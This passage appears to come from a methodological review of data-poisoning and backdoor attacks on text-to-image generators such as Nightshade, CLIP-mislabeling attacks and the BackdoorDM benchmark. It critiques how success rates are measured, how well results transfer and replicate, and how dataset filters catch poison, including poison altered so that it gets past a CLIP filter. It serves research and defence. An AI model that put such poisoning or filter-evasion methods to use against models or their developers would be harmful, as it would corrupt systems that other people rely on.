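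The most important omission is a human baseline. Shan and colleagues report how often CLIP rejected pictures from clean models, but not how often people did. If people wrongly rejected about 28% of correct pictures, compared with CLIP's 8%, their stricter standard alone could explain the five-point gap at 500 samples. To explain the six-point gap at 1,000 samples, people would have to wrongly reject about 77%, which is much less plausible. The missing baseline is a particular concern for art styles, because many people couldn't say whether a painting is a good example of Fauvism or Mannerism and might give a correct picture a low rating.

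#### Do people also penalise poor quality?

Participants were asked about accuracy, but they might reasonably decide that "a photo of a dog" doesn't describe an animal with six legs. CLIP would probably still label it a dog. This is a plausible reason why success rates were higher when people judged, though the study wasn't designed to test it.

The researchers assessed quality separately by asking participants whether pictures that had passed as correct were usable. Only 40% were usable after training on 25 Nightshade samples, and 20% after 50.

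With 50 samples, about 70% to 80% of pictures were wrong, and the other 20% to 30% passed as correct. If a fifth of those were usable, only 4% to 6% of all the pictures were both correct and usable. By that standard the attack spoiled about 95% of pictures, well above its ordinary success rate.

Most participants probably didn't rate a picture as inaccurate just because it was unusable. Shan and colleagues appear to report a success rate of 70% to 80% whether CLIP or people judge, and the rate from people would have been about 95% if they had rejected every unusable picture. So people seem to have treated accuracy and quality as mostly separate questions.

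The usability figures also lack a baseline from an unpoisoned model. Participants might have called some of that model's pictures unusable too, because generators of that period often drew hands, legs and text badly. The fall from 40% to 20% between 25 and 50 samples suggests that poison caused a good part of the problem. But damage such as a six-legged dog doesn't show that an attacker can control what the model draws.

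Asking people to also rate clean pictures would have cost very little. Participants earned $15 an hour, so if each needed five minutes for 20 pictures, their pay totaled about $230. That is less than a third of the estimated $770 cost of training one small model from scratch.

### Does CLIP agree with people in other research?

In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Mayu Otani and colleagues studied how ordinary image generators are evaluated. They reviewed 37 papers and found that many relied only on automatic measures or described their human evaluations poorly. In their own tests, the automatic measures then in use didn't match people's judgements well.

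Better judges have since appeared, but their agreement with people can decline as image generators change. *GenEval 2* (2025), by Amita Kamath and colleagues, examined the original GenEval, a popular test that relies mainly on an object detector. The original test's results matched human judgments well when it was new, but they were off by as much as 17.7% for recent generators.

That finding isn't about CLIP classifiers, and poisoning studies usually require an easier judgment, such as telling a dog from a cat rather than checking whether a picture contains three red cups to the left of a book. Still, the human ratings in the Nightshade study are for generators from 2022 and 2023, so they can't establish how well CLIP judges images from FLUX, a newer model for which Wu and colleagues reported a 99% success rate. An error of 18 percentage points would still leave that rate above 80%, so the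 attack clearly worked, but an error that large could change the ranking of FLUX, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 2.1.

Poisoned models may also produce smears, blends of two objects or blocks of colour, whereas studies of ordinary generators mostly compare judges on fairly coherent images. A judge that does well on coherent images may do badly on these damaged ones, as the CLIP threshold did with Stable Diffusion 2.1.

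### When CLIP selects, filters and scores

Several studies use CLIP both to build the experiment and to judge its results. Wu and colleagues used it to identify the concept shown in each image in their collection, and they made their poison only from images for which CLIP's confidence exceeded 99%. They counted an altered image as successfully mislabeled only if CLIP placed its caption closer to the target concept's image than to the destination's. Finally, they used a CLIP classifier to score the pictures from the poisoned model.

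Judging success with CLIP could make the attack look more reliable than it is. If the poison shows cats that CLIP recognises very easily, the generator will tend to draw similar cats, which CLIP can easily tell from dogs. Less typical poison images might lead to pictures that are harder to classify. Wu and colleagues rely on CLIP alone for their main success rates, so there are no human ratings to show how large the effect is. It is unlikely to account for most of a 95% success rate, because a picture of a typical cat is still wrong when the prompt asks for a dog.

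In another experiment, the researchers used CLIP to discard training pairs whose image and caption don't match, as a developer could. This filter removed all the ordinary poison, along with 5% of clean pairs. When the researchers altered their poison images so that CLIP would also find a close match with the false caption, the filter removed only 6% of the poison.

Those images were designed to mislead the same kind of model that scored the results. If the generator had learned to copy the misleading details, CLIP might have mistaken its cats for dogs and recorded too few successes. That doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale. In a test where the developer compressed the images before captioning them, the modified attack still succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary attack with no defence. Human ratings would be a better check, since the same CLIP errors could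 affect both figures.

Nightshade is less exposed to this problem. Its poison uses captions that the generator's text encoder, often a version of CLIP, places close to the target concept. But the changes to the images are aimed at the generator's image encoder and hardly affect models that match images with text. When Shan and colleagues tried to filter poison with such a model, it caught 89% of plain dirty-label samples but only 47% of Nightshade samples, while also discarding 10% of clean data. There is little reason to expect pictures from a Nightshade-poisoned model to mislead CLIP systematically, and the human ratings support Nightshade's results.

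Replacing CLIP with a vision-language model wouldn't necessarily remove the circularity. The mislabeling attack works by causing such models to mislabel images, and a judge from the same family as the captioner could share its weaknesses. Asking the model about specific details, as *BackdoorDM* does, is better than using a single similarity score, but researchers would still need to compare the model's answers with people's.

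Ding and colleagues' collapse theory has a similar weakness. They used CLIP to measure both the difficulty of the training data and the accuracy of the resulting models, so a strong relationship between the two could partly reflect CLIP's own biases. However, the relationship doesn't depend on having CLIP as the judge, because it also held in their ImageNet experiment, where they judged the pictures with ResNet-50, which has no connection with CLIP. As the difficulty score rose from 0.35 with no poison to 0.40, 0.57 and 0.77, overall accuracy fell from 74% to 72%, 54% and 17%.

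## How much do the chosen concepts and test prompts matter?

In the largest test of different prompts, changing the prompt made little difference. Shan and colleagues attacked SDXL with 200 Nightshade samples, and the success rate stayed between 89% and 91% across five kinds of short prompt. The choice of concept probably matters more, but the main studies average over many concepts and rarely give results for single ones. Those averages are also less certain than you would expect from the number of pictures, because pictures from one poisoned model share the same poison and training run.

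### Which words did researchers attack?

| Study | Target concepts | Destination concepts | Main test prompt | Pictures per concept |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Shan and colleagues | 91 objects and 30 art styles | Random, from the same category | "A photo of" the object or "a painting in" the style | 1,000 |
| Wu and colleagues | 25 of the 100 most common concepts in each image collection | Random, from the same 100 | Captions held out from the collection | 10 |
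| Ding and colleagues | Up to 500 frequent nouns | Random | "A photo of" the object | 5 |
| Wu, Yu and colleagues | "Cat" and "dog" | Four hateful memes | "A photo of a" cat or dog | 100 |

Most of the chosen concepts are things almost anyone can recognise in a picture, such as the forks, giraffes and fire hydrants on the Nightshade list. People also ask image generators for places, celebrities, moods and events, which the main results don't cover.

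Wu and colleagues attacked common concepts, which probably made the attack harder. But they used only images that CLIP matched to their concept with more than 99% confidence, which probably made it easier. They didn't try rarer concepts or a lower threshold, so the size of each effect is unknown.

Their later tests, of defences and of commercial captioners, used only the four pairs of concepts whose altered images had fooled the captioner most often. The 94% success rate against compressed images therefore comes from a different set of concepts than the 95% for the ordinary attack. The figures are close enough to show that the attack still worked after compression, but the one-point difference is not meaningful.

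### Are rare words and art styles easier to corrupt?

Shan and colleagues compared 15 objects and found that rare words were easier to corrupt, but a generator may also draw rare things badly before anyone attacks it. In *FailureAtlas*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues searched for combinations of concepts that ordinary generators get wrong and found more than 247,000 groups of errors in Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone. They linked these errors to scarce training data.

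If a poisoning study counts every wrong picture as a success, rare words could seem easier to poison than they are, because some of the errors would have occurred without poisoning. The clean models in the Nightshade study failed less than 8% of the time on average, so such errors can't explain much of the overall success rate. But they could be concentrated in a few rare words and strengthen the correlation between rarity and poisoning success. Subtracting each word's clean error rate from its success rate would show whether they do.

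Rarity could also help explain why plain dirty-label poison corrupted art styles more easily than objects in all four models that Shan and colleagues tested. In their frequency table, only 0.036% of image-caption pairs are related to "anime" and 0.047% to "fantasy", both less than a third of the average for the attacked concepts. A fair comparison would match each style with an object that has about as many related images. Styles make up a quarter of the 121 concepts, so a study of objects alone might have reported lower average attack success.

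### Does the destination matter?

Most pairs in these experiments are more like "hat" and "banana", another of the Nightshade paper's examples, than the usual example in which "dog" produces cats. The Nightshade list has about a dozen animals, so a random destination for "dog" would be another animal only about one time in eight.

Such different pairs make success easy to recognise. With a closer pair, the generator might learn the replacement more readily, but the result would be harder to tell from a correct picture. One of the dirty-label examples turns "sport car" into "Tesla", and a Tesla is arguably a reasonable response to a request for a sports car. Neither Shan and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues report success rates by how similar the two concepts are.

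Wu, Yu and colleagues give some evidence that the pairing of meme and target word matters. With five samples of their frog meme, similarity was 49% when the target word was "dog" and 85% when it was "cartoon frog". Part of that gap must have existed before the attack, since an unpoisoned model would already draw something like the meme when asked for a cartoon frog. But results also differed widely between memes when the target word was always "cat".

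An attacker can choose a favourable pair, but testing randomly chosen pairs gives a better idea of how well the attack works in general. Researchers could report results for both kinds of pair and list every pair with its result.

### Do longer prompts weaken the attack?

Shan and colleagues tested more varied prompts on SDXL models poisoned with 200 samples. They used the four kinds of longer prompt from earlier work on teaching generators to draw a particular subject, and generated five images per prompt.

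| Kind of prompt | Example | Prompts per concept | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Default | "A photo of a dog" | 1 | 91% |
| New setting | "A dog in Amazon rainforest" | 20 | 90% |
| Viewpoint | "Back view of a dog" | 4 | 91% |
| Artistic style | "A dog in style of Van Gogh" | 195 | 90% |
| Changed property | "A blue dog" | 100 | 89% |

This is good evidence that the attack doesn't depend on the exact words "a photo of". Wu, Yu and colleagues found the same on a smaller scale. Similarity to their meme was 80.9% for "a photo of", 80.5% for "an image of" and 82.1% for "a picture of". Adding an adjective such as "popular" or "political" also made little difference.

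The 319 longer prompts have limited variety. Nearly two-thirds of them ask for a dog in some artist's style, and most of the rest change a property such as the dog's colour. In all the examples, the attacked word names the only main object. The prompts also suit objects much better than styles, because it makes little sense to specify the colour of a style such as Cubism.

Two hundred samples is also a strong attack. When nearly every picture is wrong, it is hard to see whether the attack affects some prompts less than others. The same test with 50 samples, where the default prompt gave 70% to 80%, would be more informative.

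For a harder test, the researchers took 20 prompts of more than 30 words from the Midjourney showcase website and replaced the main object in each with the attacked concept. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. They don't say which model or how many poison samples they used, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 91% for the default prompt.

If the SDXL setup was the same, the share of correct pictures may have roughly doubled, from 9% to almost 20%, possibly because the attacked word is a small part of a long prompt whose other words still describe the original object. But swapping the object can also produce an odd prompt, such as a banana with a white and blue body, which an unpoisoned model might draw badly too. Shan and colleagues report no error rate for an unpoisoned model on any of the longer prompts.

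Prompts with several objects are almost untested. Ding and colleagues show images for "a photo of dog wearing hat" and "a photo of book under the clock", but only as examples of a collapsed model, and they report no success rate. Shan and colleagues poisoned "dog" and "fantasy art" in the same model and show that a prompt containing both produced a cat in an impressionist style. In an ordinary request, only one word would be poisoned. The model might replace the dog with a cat and leave the hat unchanged, or the attack might fail because the rest of the scene suggests a dog. Wu, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that real prompts often contain several concepts and leave such prompts for future work.

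### What if the user chooses a different word?

Someone who wants a picture of a dog may ask for a puppy or a husky. Some image services use a language model to rewrite short prompts in more detail, which could replace the attacked word or surround it with other descriptions. None of these studies tested rewritten prompts, but Shan and colleagues tested related words.

They measured the distance between each word and the poisoned concept in the generator's text encoder, where similar words lie close together. The table gives the average success rate on SDXL for about 2,000 words.

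| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of words | 100 samples | 200 samples | 300 samples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The concept itself | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Replacing "dog" with a close synonym would therefore give little protection. Testing only the attacked word also understates the harm, because 200 samples aimed at one concept spoiled most pictures for about 18 other concepts. After 200 samples poisoned an art style, prompts that named only an artist known for that style also failed 91% to 96% of the time, depending on the model.

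The captions on the poison images affect which prompts fail. Adding captions about related concepts raised the success rate for words at a distance of 3 to 6 from 79% to 90% with 200 samples. For the concept itself, the rate fell slightly, from 96% to 94%. An attack tuned for "a photo of a dog" may therefore look a little stronger on the default prompt but be weaker against the ways people ask for dogs in practice.

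### Why a thousand pictures are not a thousand trials

Shan and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures per concept, each from different random noise. This measures precisely how often one poisoned model fails on one word, but not how much the result would change with another word, destination concept or training run.

Suppose an attack always works on four words in five and works half the time on the rest, so its true average is 90%. A study of a single word would report either about 100% or about 50%, however many pictures it used. With several words, the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one, is:

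standard error = √(s²/k + v/(k·n))

k is the number of words, n is the number of pictures per word, s is the standard deviation of the success rate across words (0.2 in this example), and v is the average variance between pictures of the same word (0.05).

| Words | Pictures per word | Standard error if every picture were independent | Actual standard error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.9 points | 20 points |
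| 25 | 10 | 1.9 points | 4.2 points |
| 25 | 1,000 | 0.2 points | 4.0 points |
| 121 | 1,000 | 0.1 points | 1.8 points |
| 250 | 1 | 1.9 points | 1.9 points |

Making a hundred times as many pictures for the same 25 words hardly reduces the error in the estimated average. Spreading 250 pictures over 250 words, instead of 25, cuts the error by more than half. For estimating the average, the Nightshade study's 121 concepts are a strength, but its 1,000 pictures per concept are mostly unnecessary.

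Training runs are another source of error. Each run may use different clean images or process them in a different order, so the same poison can have a stronger or weaker effect. If this variation shifts the success rate by a standard deviation of 3 points, the error for 25 words with 10 pictures each, all in one model, rises from 4.2 to 5.2 points. Only training more models can reduce the error that comes from differences between runs.

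The CIFAR-10 results from Ding and colleagues show that a result can mislead even when it is based on many pictures. The model drew unpoisoned classes correctly 62% of the time when two classes were poisoned, but 87% of the time when eight were. With 1,000 pictures per class, chance variation between pictures can explain less than about a point of either figure. More poison presumably didn't improve the model. The two unpoisoned classes in the second test were probably easier to draw, or that training run went better.

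### How often did researchers repeat their experiments?

Shan and colleagues report no repeated training runs, give no margins of error in their tables, and don't say how many models each average covers. Each SDXL model probably had only one or a few poisoned concepts, because distant words still worked about 95% of the time. If so, the averages cover many training runs as well as many concepts, which makes them more reliable. Doing the same for the model trained from scratch would take 968 processor-days for a single poison count (121 models at eight days each), so the researchers may have tested fewer concepts or put several into each model.

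Judging by the paper's own figures, the uncertainty seems to be more than one or two percentage points. With 200 samples, the success rate on SDXL is 91% in the test of different prompts and 96% in the test of related words. Both are CLIP-based averages for the attacked concept, and the difference is far too large to come from the random noise used to generate each image. The tests may have used different concepts or different training runs.

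For Stable Diffusion 2.1, Wu and colleagues give margins of one or two percentage points, which they call standard deviations. These can't describe the variation between concepts, because with ten pictures per concept, chance alone would make the rates for individual concepts vary by about 7 points around an average of 95%. The margins almost exactly match the chance error expected from 250 independent pictures, so they probably leave out most of the uncertainty about concepts and all of the uncertainty about training runs.

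Their six main results for that model, one for each pairing of image collection and captioner, are the closest thing to repeated runs. The success rates have a standard deviation of 3.6 points, about twice the margins in the table. Some of that spread comes from real differences between the collections and captioners, but it is still a reason not to read much into the one-point gap between Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. FLUX's lead of 4 or 5 points is somewhat better evidence, because all three models got the same poison and differences between concepts partly cancel out, though each result comes from one training run.

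The single-concept test by Ding and colleagues may be based on only 25 pictures, if they made five for each of the five attacked concepts, as in their main tests. The 12% that still matched the prompt would then be 3 pictures. Even if every picture were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 30%.

Wu, Yu and colleagues tested the effect of adding one clean picture to the poison. They ran the test five times, each with a randomly chosen picture, and reported the average. This is good practice, though the spread between runs would have been as useful as the average.

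### What would a representative test contain?

The choice of prompts can change which of several ordinary image generators looks better. *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (2024) introduced a large set of prompts and human ratings, and found that using a single task or a single way of collecting ratings could be misleading. Rankings became consistent only with a comprehensive set of prompts, or with prompts that people had checked and found reliable. The same probably applies to poisoned models, especially when their success rates differ by only a few points.

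A representative test would draw target concepts at random from several frequency bands, so that it included both very common words and rare names. Within each band it would cover objects, styles, people and actions, and pair each target with one similar and one very different destination concept. The researchers would fix this list before training so that they didn't end up reporting only the pairs that happened to work.

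The test prompts should come from real users. Shan and colleagues took the ten common words in their frequency table from a public collection of about 250,000 Midjourney prompts and images. They could have drawn prompts containing each attacked word from the same collection and used them unchanged. Some would mention the word only in passing, and others would use it in a different sense. For example, "orange" and "mouse" are both on the Nightshade list, and a request for an orange cat would show whether poisoning the fruit also affects the colour. Testing each prompt again after a language model has rewritten it would show how much of the attack survives in services that rewrite users' prompts.

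Researchers should also run each prompt on a matching model trained without poison. A fixed list of prompts will still miss some damage. *FailureAtlas* instead uses software to search for the smallest combinations of concepts that make a generator fail. Running such a search on both the poisoned and unpoisoned models and comparing the results could reveal damage to words nobody had thought to test.

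Most of this would add little computing time to an experiment. Generating one image from each of a thousand different prompts takes about as long as generating a thousand images from "a photo of a dog". Repeating the training takes the most time, but at the speed Wu and colleagues report, updating five poisoned and five clean copies of Stable Diffusion 2.1 would take only about 12 days on one processor.

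## Do the results survive a change of laboratory or training setup?

The published evidence doesn't yet show whether the results survive a change of laboratory or training setup. Nightshade, the collapse study and the mislabeling study all come from one group at the University of Chicago, and Shawn Shan, Haitao Zheng and Ben Zhao co-wrote all three. Tests by other groups have changed so much of the original setup that they neither confirm nor refute the original results.

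Researchers outside the Chicago group have also found the general effect. Zhai and colleagues, Jang and colleagues, and Wu, Yu and colleagues each changed what a generator draws by tampering with its training images. The more surprising claims come only from the Chicago group, including the claim that a hundred or so correctly captioned pictures can make a generator draw something else for an ordinary word, and the estimate that an attacker needs about 2% as many poison samples as there are related clean images.

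A group that reuses its own methods can unknowingly repeat a choice that favours its results. Ding and colleagues took their learning rate from the Nightshade study. If that rate suits poison unusually well, it would inflate both sets of results, and their agreement would not be evidence that the results hold at other learning rates.

### What have outside groups tested?

A replication of Nightshade's main experiment would update a similar model on a similar random sample of web images, with 50 to 200 Nightshade images mixed in, and count how many wrong pictures the model generates. This would need only modest resources. Shan and colleagues needed 94 seconds on average to make one poison image, so 200 would take about five hours, and updating a Stable Diffusion model takes a day or so on one high-end processor. They have also released Nightshade as a standalone app, which people downloaded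 250,000 times in the first five days. The downloads don't show that the images work, because artists who use the app can't see what happens in anyone's training run.

Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, examined images altered with Nightshade and with Glaze, the Chicago group's earlier style-protection tool. They found that the alterations closely follow each picture's content, and that altered pictures still group by what they show. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Nightshade's aim of making dogs resemble cats to a generator, because the grouping is in the features of a model built to detect such alterations, which may represent pictures differently from a generator's image encoder. Martin and colleagues cite the original papers for the claim that the attack works on generators, so their study doesn't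 independently test it.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Customization under Fire*, did train on Nightshade images, and the attack failed. (This is a different Chen from the one who led the Stable Diffusion 3 backdoor study.) They study LoRAs, small add-ons that people share online to give a generator a new style or character. They tested several published attacks for comparison, including Nightshade and the Chicago group's mislabeling attack. The table shows how often the planted content appeared in the pictures, according to GPT-4o or another automatic judge, with some checking by people.

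| Content the attack tried to plant | Nightshade | Mislabeling attack | Add-ons without poison |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A phishing link | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A Nike logo for "sportswear" | 6% | 7.4% | 4% |
| Blood and gore | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sexual content | 1% | 1.2% | 0% |

The base model drew a Nike logo for "sportswear" 13.8% of the time with no add-on and 4.4% to 11% of the time with various clean add-ons, so the 6% rate isn't evidence of even a weak effect.

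### Was it a fair test of Nightshade?

Chen and colleagues asked a fair question about add-ons, but their experiment is a poor test of the original claim. They say that attacks built for full training on large datasets are "not directly comparable" to their setting. They gave every method 50 images, of which 10 were poison. That 20% share is far higher than in the Nightshade study, but the number of poison images is far lower, and the number seems to matter more. Shan and colleagues report success rates of 70% to 80% with 50 poison samples, five times as many as Chen and colleagues used. They also wrote that Nightshade is for corrupting a base model, and contrasted it with tools meant to stop people from training on 10 or 20 pictures by one artist.

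The add-on format can't be the whole explanation, because Jang and colleagues also trained LoRAs and their attack often worked. When they used 750 poison images, their logo attack on "backpack" worked in 78.5% of pictures, but with 30 it worked in only 8.5%. Their update set was much larger, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that ten images may be too few for this kind of training.

Chen and colleagues also tested ordinary training on poisoned data, with no special technique. It scored 0% for the link, 0% for gore and about 1% for sexual content, so Nightshade probably did not fail because of its disguise. Their own attack succeeded in 87% to 97% of pictures, which shows that an add-on can hold such content. But they controlled the training, which someone who only posts pictures online cannot do.

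Scoring is also a problem, because Shan and colleagues count any picture that no longer shows the target concept as a success, whereas the add-on tests looked for something extra in the picture. If the poison had turned "sportswear" into furniture, the first rule would have recorded a success and the second a failure. In describing the comparison attacks, Chen and colleagues don't say how they adapted Nightshade to planting a logo or a link, so it is hard to know what the altered images were supposed to teach the model.

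In this test, a few Nightshade images had no measurable effect on a small add-on, which is useful to know for anyone hoping to spoil one that way. The result gives almost no information about a base model updated with 100 or 200 such images.

### Does poison made for one model work on another?

Most of the Nightshade tests used poison made with a clean copy of the model under attack, which a real attacker may not have. In one experiment, Shan and colleagues also made the poison with other models, using 200 poison samples each time, and published the success rate for every combination of models.

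| Model used to make the poison | Attack on the model trained from scratch | On Stable Diffusion 2 | On SDXL | On DeepFloyd |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model trained from scratch | 96% | 76% | 72% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 87% | 87% | 78% | 86% |
| SDXL | 90% | 85% | 91% | 90% |
| DeepFloyd | 87% | 81% | 80% | 90% |

The average success rate was 91% when the two models matched and 83% when they differed, with a range of 72% to 90% in the latter case. These are high rates for a clean-label attack. If the alteration didn't carry over at all, a Nightshade image of a dog would just be a correctly captioned image of a dog, and the success rate would stay below a clean model's 8%.

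The curve is already flattening at 200 samples, so a drop of eight points there can reflect a large loss of strength. In a separate test, 100 samples made with SDXL itself gave 85% on SDXL. The 200 samples made with any of the other three models gave only 72% to 80%. The two tests aren't perfectly comparable, but poison made with the wrong model seems to be about half as effective per image, or less. Shan and colleagues didn't report the grid for 50 or 100 samples, where the difference would probably be larger. The headline figure of a hundred images therefore applies to an attacker who has the right model.

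### Why does the same group say that poison rarely transfers?

Two years later, in the mislabeling paper, Wu and colleagues wrote that clean-label poison computed for one model is likely to have "low impact on other models". Four of that paper's six authors had also worked on Nightshade. The passage cites no experiment and is part of their case for a new kind of attack. The measured 72% should count for more than an untested expectation, but the researchers who worked on both papers evidently didn't think it settled the matter for other models.

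The two statements would be compatible if the four models in the grid were unusually alike. A Nightshade image works by misleading the image encoder, so poison should transfer best between generators whose encoders are the same or closely related. Shan and colleagues don't say which of their models share an encoder. The most likely pair is Stable Diffusion 2 and the model trained from scratch, because the latter exactly followed the configuration of Rombach and colleagues, and the original Stable Diffusion encoder came from the same line of work. For SDXL, Podell and colleagues kept the earlier encoder's design but trained it from scratch. Three of the four models thus have encoders that are at least related, and high transfer among them would be weak evidence about a generator whose encoder has a different design.

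DeepFloyd doesn't fit this account. It generates pixels directly, without first compressing pictures into latents, so it has no encoder like Stable Diffusion's to mislead. Yet poison made with SDXL worked on it 90% of the time, as often as poison made with DeepFloyd itself. The paper doesn't state what feature extractor was used for DeepFloyd. Perhaps the faint changes carry enough of the destination concept for a model to learn it from the pixels alone. If so, poison could transfer much more widely than Wu and colleagues expect. But this 90% is the least expected figure in the grid, so it is the one that most needs to be replicated by a second laboratory.

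The grid also can't isolate the encoder's effect, because the attacker uses the model in three ways. Its text encoder helps choose the captions, it generates the pictures of the destination concept that the poison imitates, and its feature extractor guides the alteration. Poison from the small model trained from scratch did worst on all three finished models, which may be because that model draws less convincing bananas and cats, regardless of its encoder. Shan and colleagues similarly suggest that SDXL is a strong source because a better model extracts features that generalise more widely. Making all the poison from the same captions and destination pictures, and changing only the feature extractor, would show how much the encoder matters.

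### How much can the training setup change a result?

Research on image classifiers had the same problem earlier. In *Just How Toxic Is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested published attacks under common conditions, because earlier papers had each tested them differently. They found that success depended heavily on details of the test. Several attacks that did well when researchers retrained only the last part of an already trained network hardly ever worked when they trained the whole network from scratch on the poisoned data.

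The warning applies to any success rate from a single setup, but the specific failure doesn't apply to Nightshade. Most of those attacks tried to make a classifier mislabel one chosen picture, whereas Nightshade tries to change the images a generator produces for a given word. Shan and colleagues also tested Nightshade on a model trained from scratch, the test that the classifier attacks failed, and it worked, though no other group has repeated that test.

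A closer precedent, on image generators, is *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which re-tested Glaze and similar style-protection tools. The measured protection depended on how the imitator fine-tuned the generator, and under a different setup the tools protected less well than their makers' tests had suggested. Human raters compared the imitations, so an automatic score can't explain the difference.

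This case involves the same family of generators as Nightshade, the same kind of faint alteration and, for Glaze, the same research group, so it is more plausible that Nightshade's rates would change if another group did the training. The direction and size of the change are harder to predict. Someone imitating a style trains on a few pictures, nearly all of them altered, and has every reason to adjust the training until the results are good. A company that updates a model on millions of pictures wouldn't notice a hundred poisoned ones, so it would have no reason to adjust its training to counter them.

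*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (Styborski, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why such details matter. Textual inversion leaves the whole generator fixed and learns a representation of one new word from a handful of pictures. The poisons in this study are meant to make those pictures useless for training. The researchers compared Stable Diffusion 1.5's prediction error on 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned images at 21 noise levels. The poison raised the error at some levels and left it unchanged at others. It also shifted learning from the object in the picture towards irrelevant areas.

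Developers decide how often each noise level is used in training. Two laboratories could therefore measure different effects even if they trained on identical poisoned images for the same number of steps. The pattern may not be the same for Nightshade, because its alterations have another purpose and updating a whole denoiser is a much bigger change than learning one word. An outside group would also have to guess the training settings that the Nightshade paper omits.

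### What does a shared benchmark fix?

*BackdoorDM*, the benchmark by Lin and colleagues, re-runs nine attacks on diffusion models. Nightshade isn't among them, and most of the nine need a secret trigger and control over the training. But the benchmark includes the attack by Zhai and colleagues, so we can compare an original result with an outside one, which is rare.

Zhai and colleagues reported a 65.8% success rate for the attack that turns a dog into a cat. In the benchmark, the same attack, also with 500 samples, succeeded 40.3% of the time when measured with GPT-4o and 24.8% when measured with an ordinary image classifier. The classifier probably undercounted successes, since it recognised the dog in only 54% of this model's pictures for prompts without the trigger. If it missed cats equally often, the 24.8% would correspond to about 46%, which is still about 20 points below the original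 result. The easier version of the attack, which puts a fixed patch in the corner, was at least as successful in the benchmark (99.6%) as in the original experiments (88.5% to 98.8%).

The re-run used Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of 1.4 and a different judge, so we can't attribute the drop to any one change. The test prompts are an unlikely cause, since Lin and colleagues took them from a sample that Zhai and colleagues had already used. The contrast between the two goals suggests that a result is more fragile when the model has to unlearn something. Lin and colleagues similarly conclude that targets may be easier when they don't conflict with the original picture. Nightshade's goal does conflict with the original picture.

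One of the nine, BiBadDiff, works purely by mislabeling training images, without changing the training process, so it is the most similar to dirty-label poisoning. It had a low success rate of 34.1%. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because its designers had tested it with simple prompts such as "a photo of a" followed by a class name, while the benchmark uses fuller descriptions. That may be right, but the model also got only 19% of the details right for prompts with no attack in them, compared with 85% for the other patch attack. This points to general damage to the model, so the low success rate may reflect a training run that went wrong as much as a weak attack.

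Lin and colleagues also found Stable Diffusion 2 generally harder to attack than 1.5, and suggest that more varied training data made version 2 more robust. An earlier paper on copyright attacks, *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*, argued the opposite. Both could be right about the attacks they studied, so neither is a general rule for how the next model will respond.

For most of its text-to-image attacks, *BackdoorDM* standardizes the base model, the sources of the training pairs and test captions, and the judge. It also gives all five object-replacement attacks the same task, turning "dog" into "cat". It keeps the amount of poison and the attacker's powers from each method's original design.

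| What the attacker changes | Poisoned samples | Running time | Success rate (GPT-4o) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The text encoder | 25,600 | 5 minutes | 96.8% |
| The representation of one word | 6 | 39 minutes | 88.7% |
| Selected weights, edited directly | 0 | 17 seconds | 61.1% |
| The model, by personalising it on a few pictures | 6 | 44 minutes | 51.3% |
| The denoiser, with an altered training objective | 500 | 3.9 hours | 40.3% |

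In this table, attacks using six samples and no samples both outperform one using 500, because the attackers have different kinds of access. The table is a fair guide to which method a person with full control of a model might prefer, but it doesn't show how many pictures someone would have to post online.

A shared test for poisoned web images would have to fix other conditions, above all the number of clean pictures of the attacked word and the number of times the model trains on each image. It would also need to cover several words and include repeated training runs. *BackdoorDM* tests object replacement on a single pair and gives no margins of error.

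## What do the results say about production image generators?

The experiments are a fair guide to what could happen when a small developer updates an open model on a few hundred thousand web images, but not to what would happen with generators that large companies train on billions of images, because those images pass through several steps that the experiments simplify or leave out. There doesn't seem to be a publicly documented case of poisoned web images harming a released image generator, but such harm could easily go unnoticed.

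### Does the image get into the dataset?

The Nightshade and mislabeling experiments begin with the poison already in the training data. A real attacker has to post poisoned images online and hope that a developer collects them. Shan and colleagues expected developers to miss a large portion of them, which is one reason they wanted an attack that needs few samples.

Some datasets can contain hardly any new poison. *MONET* (2026) describes an open dataset for training image generators that drew on 2.9 billion raw image-text pairs. More than 2.8 billion of these came from LAION, COYO and CC12M, public collections that are older than Nightshade and so don't include altered pictures that artists post today.

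Developers then discard much of what they collect. Tencent's Hunyuan team started with over 10 billion raw images and kept fewer than 45% of them, according to the *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025). The team removed images that were blurry, badly exposed, watermarked or flagged by a detector as AI-generated. It also dropped every image from sources with a high share of AI-generated content, which would have removed any poisoned images from those sources too. *MONET* kept 103.8 million pairs, about one in 28.

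Heavy filtering weakens an attack only if it removes poisoned images at a higher rate than clean ones. If it removes both at the same rate, the attacker has to post more images, but fewer clean images remain to counteract the poisoned ones that survive. Quality filters may not remove poison at a higher rate. Wu and colleagues tested one that scores visual appeal, set to discard 5% of clean images, and it removed only 6% of their poison.

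Deduplication would stop some attacks but not others. The Hunyuan team first removed exact copies, then used clusters of similar images to find more duplicates. Such filtering would have badly weakened the attack in the CLIP experiment that used 1,000 copies of each chosen picture. It should affect Nightshade much less, because Nightshade alters a different photograph for each sample.

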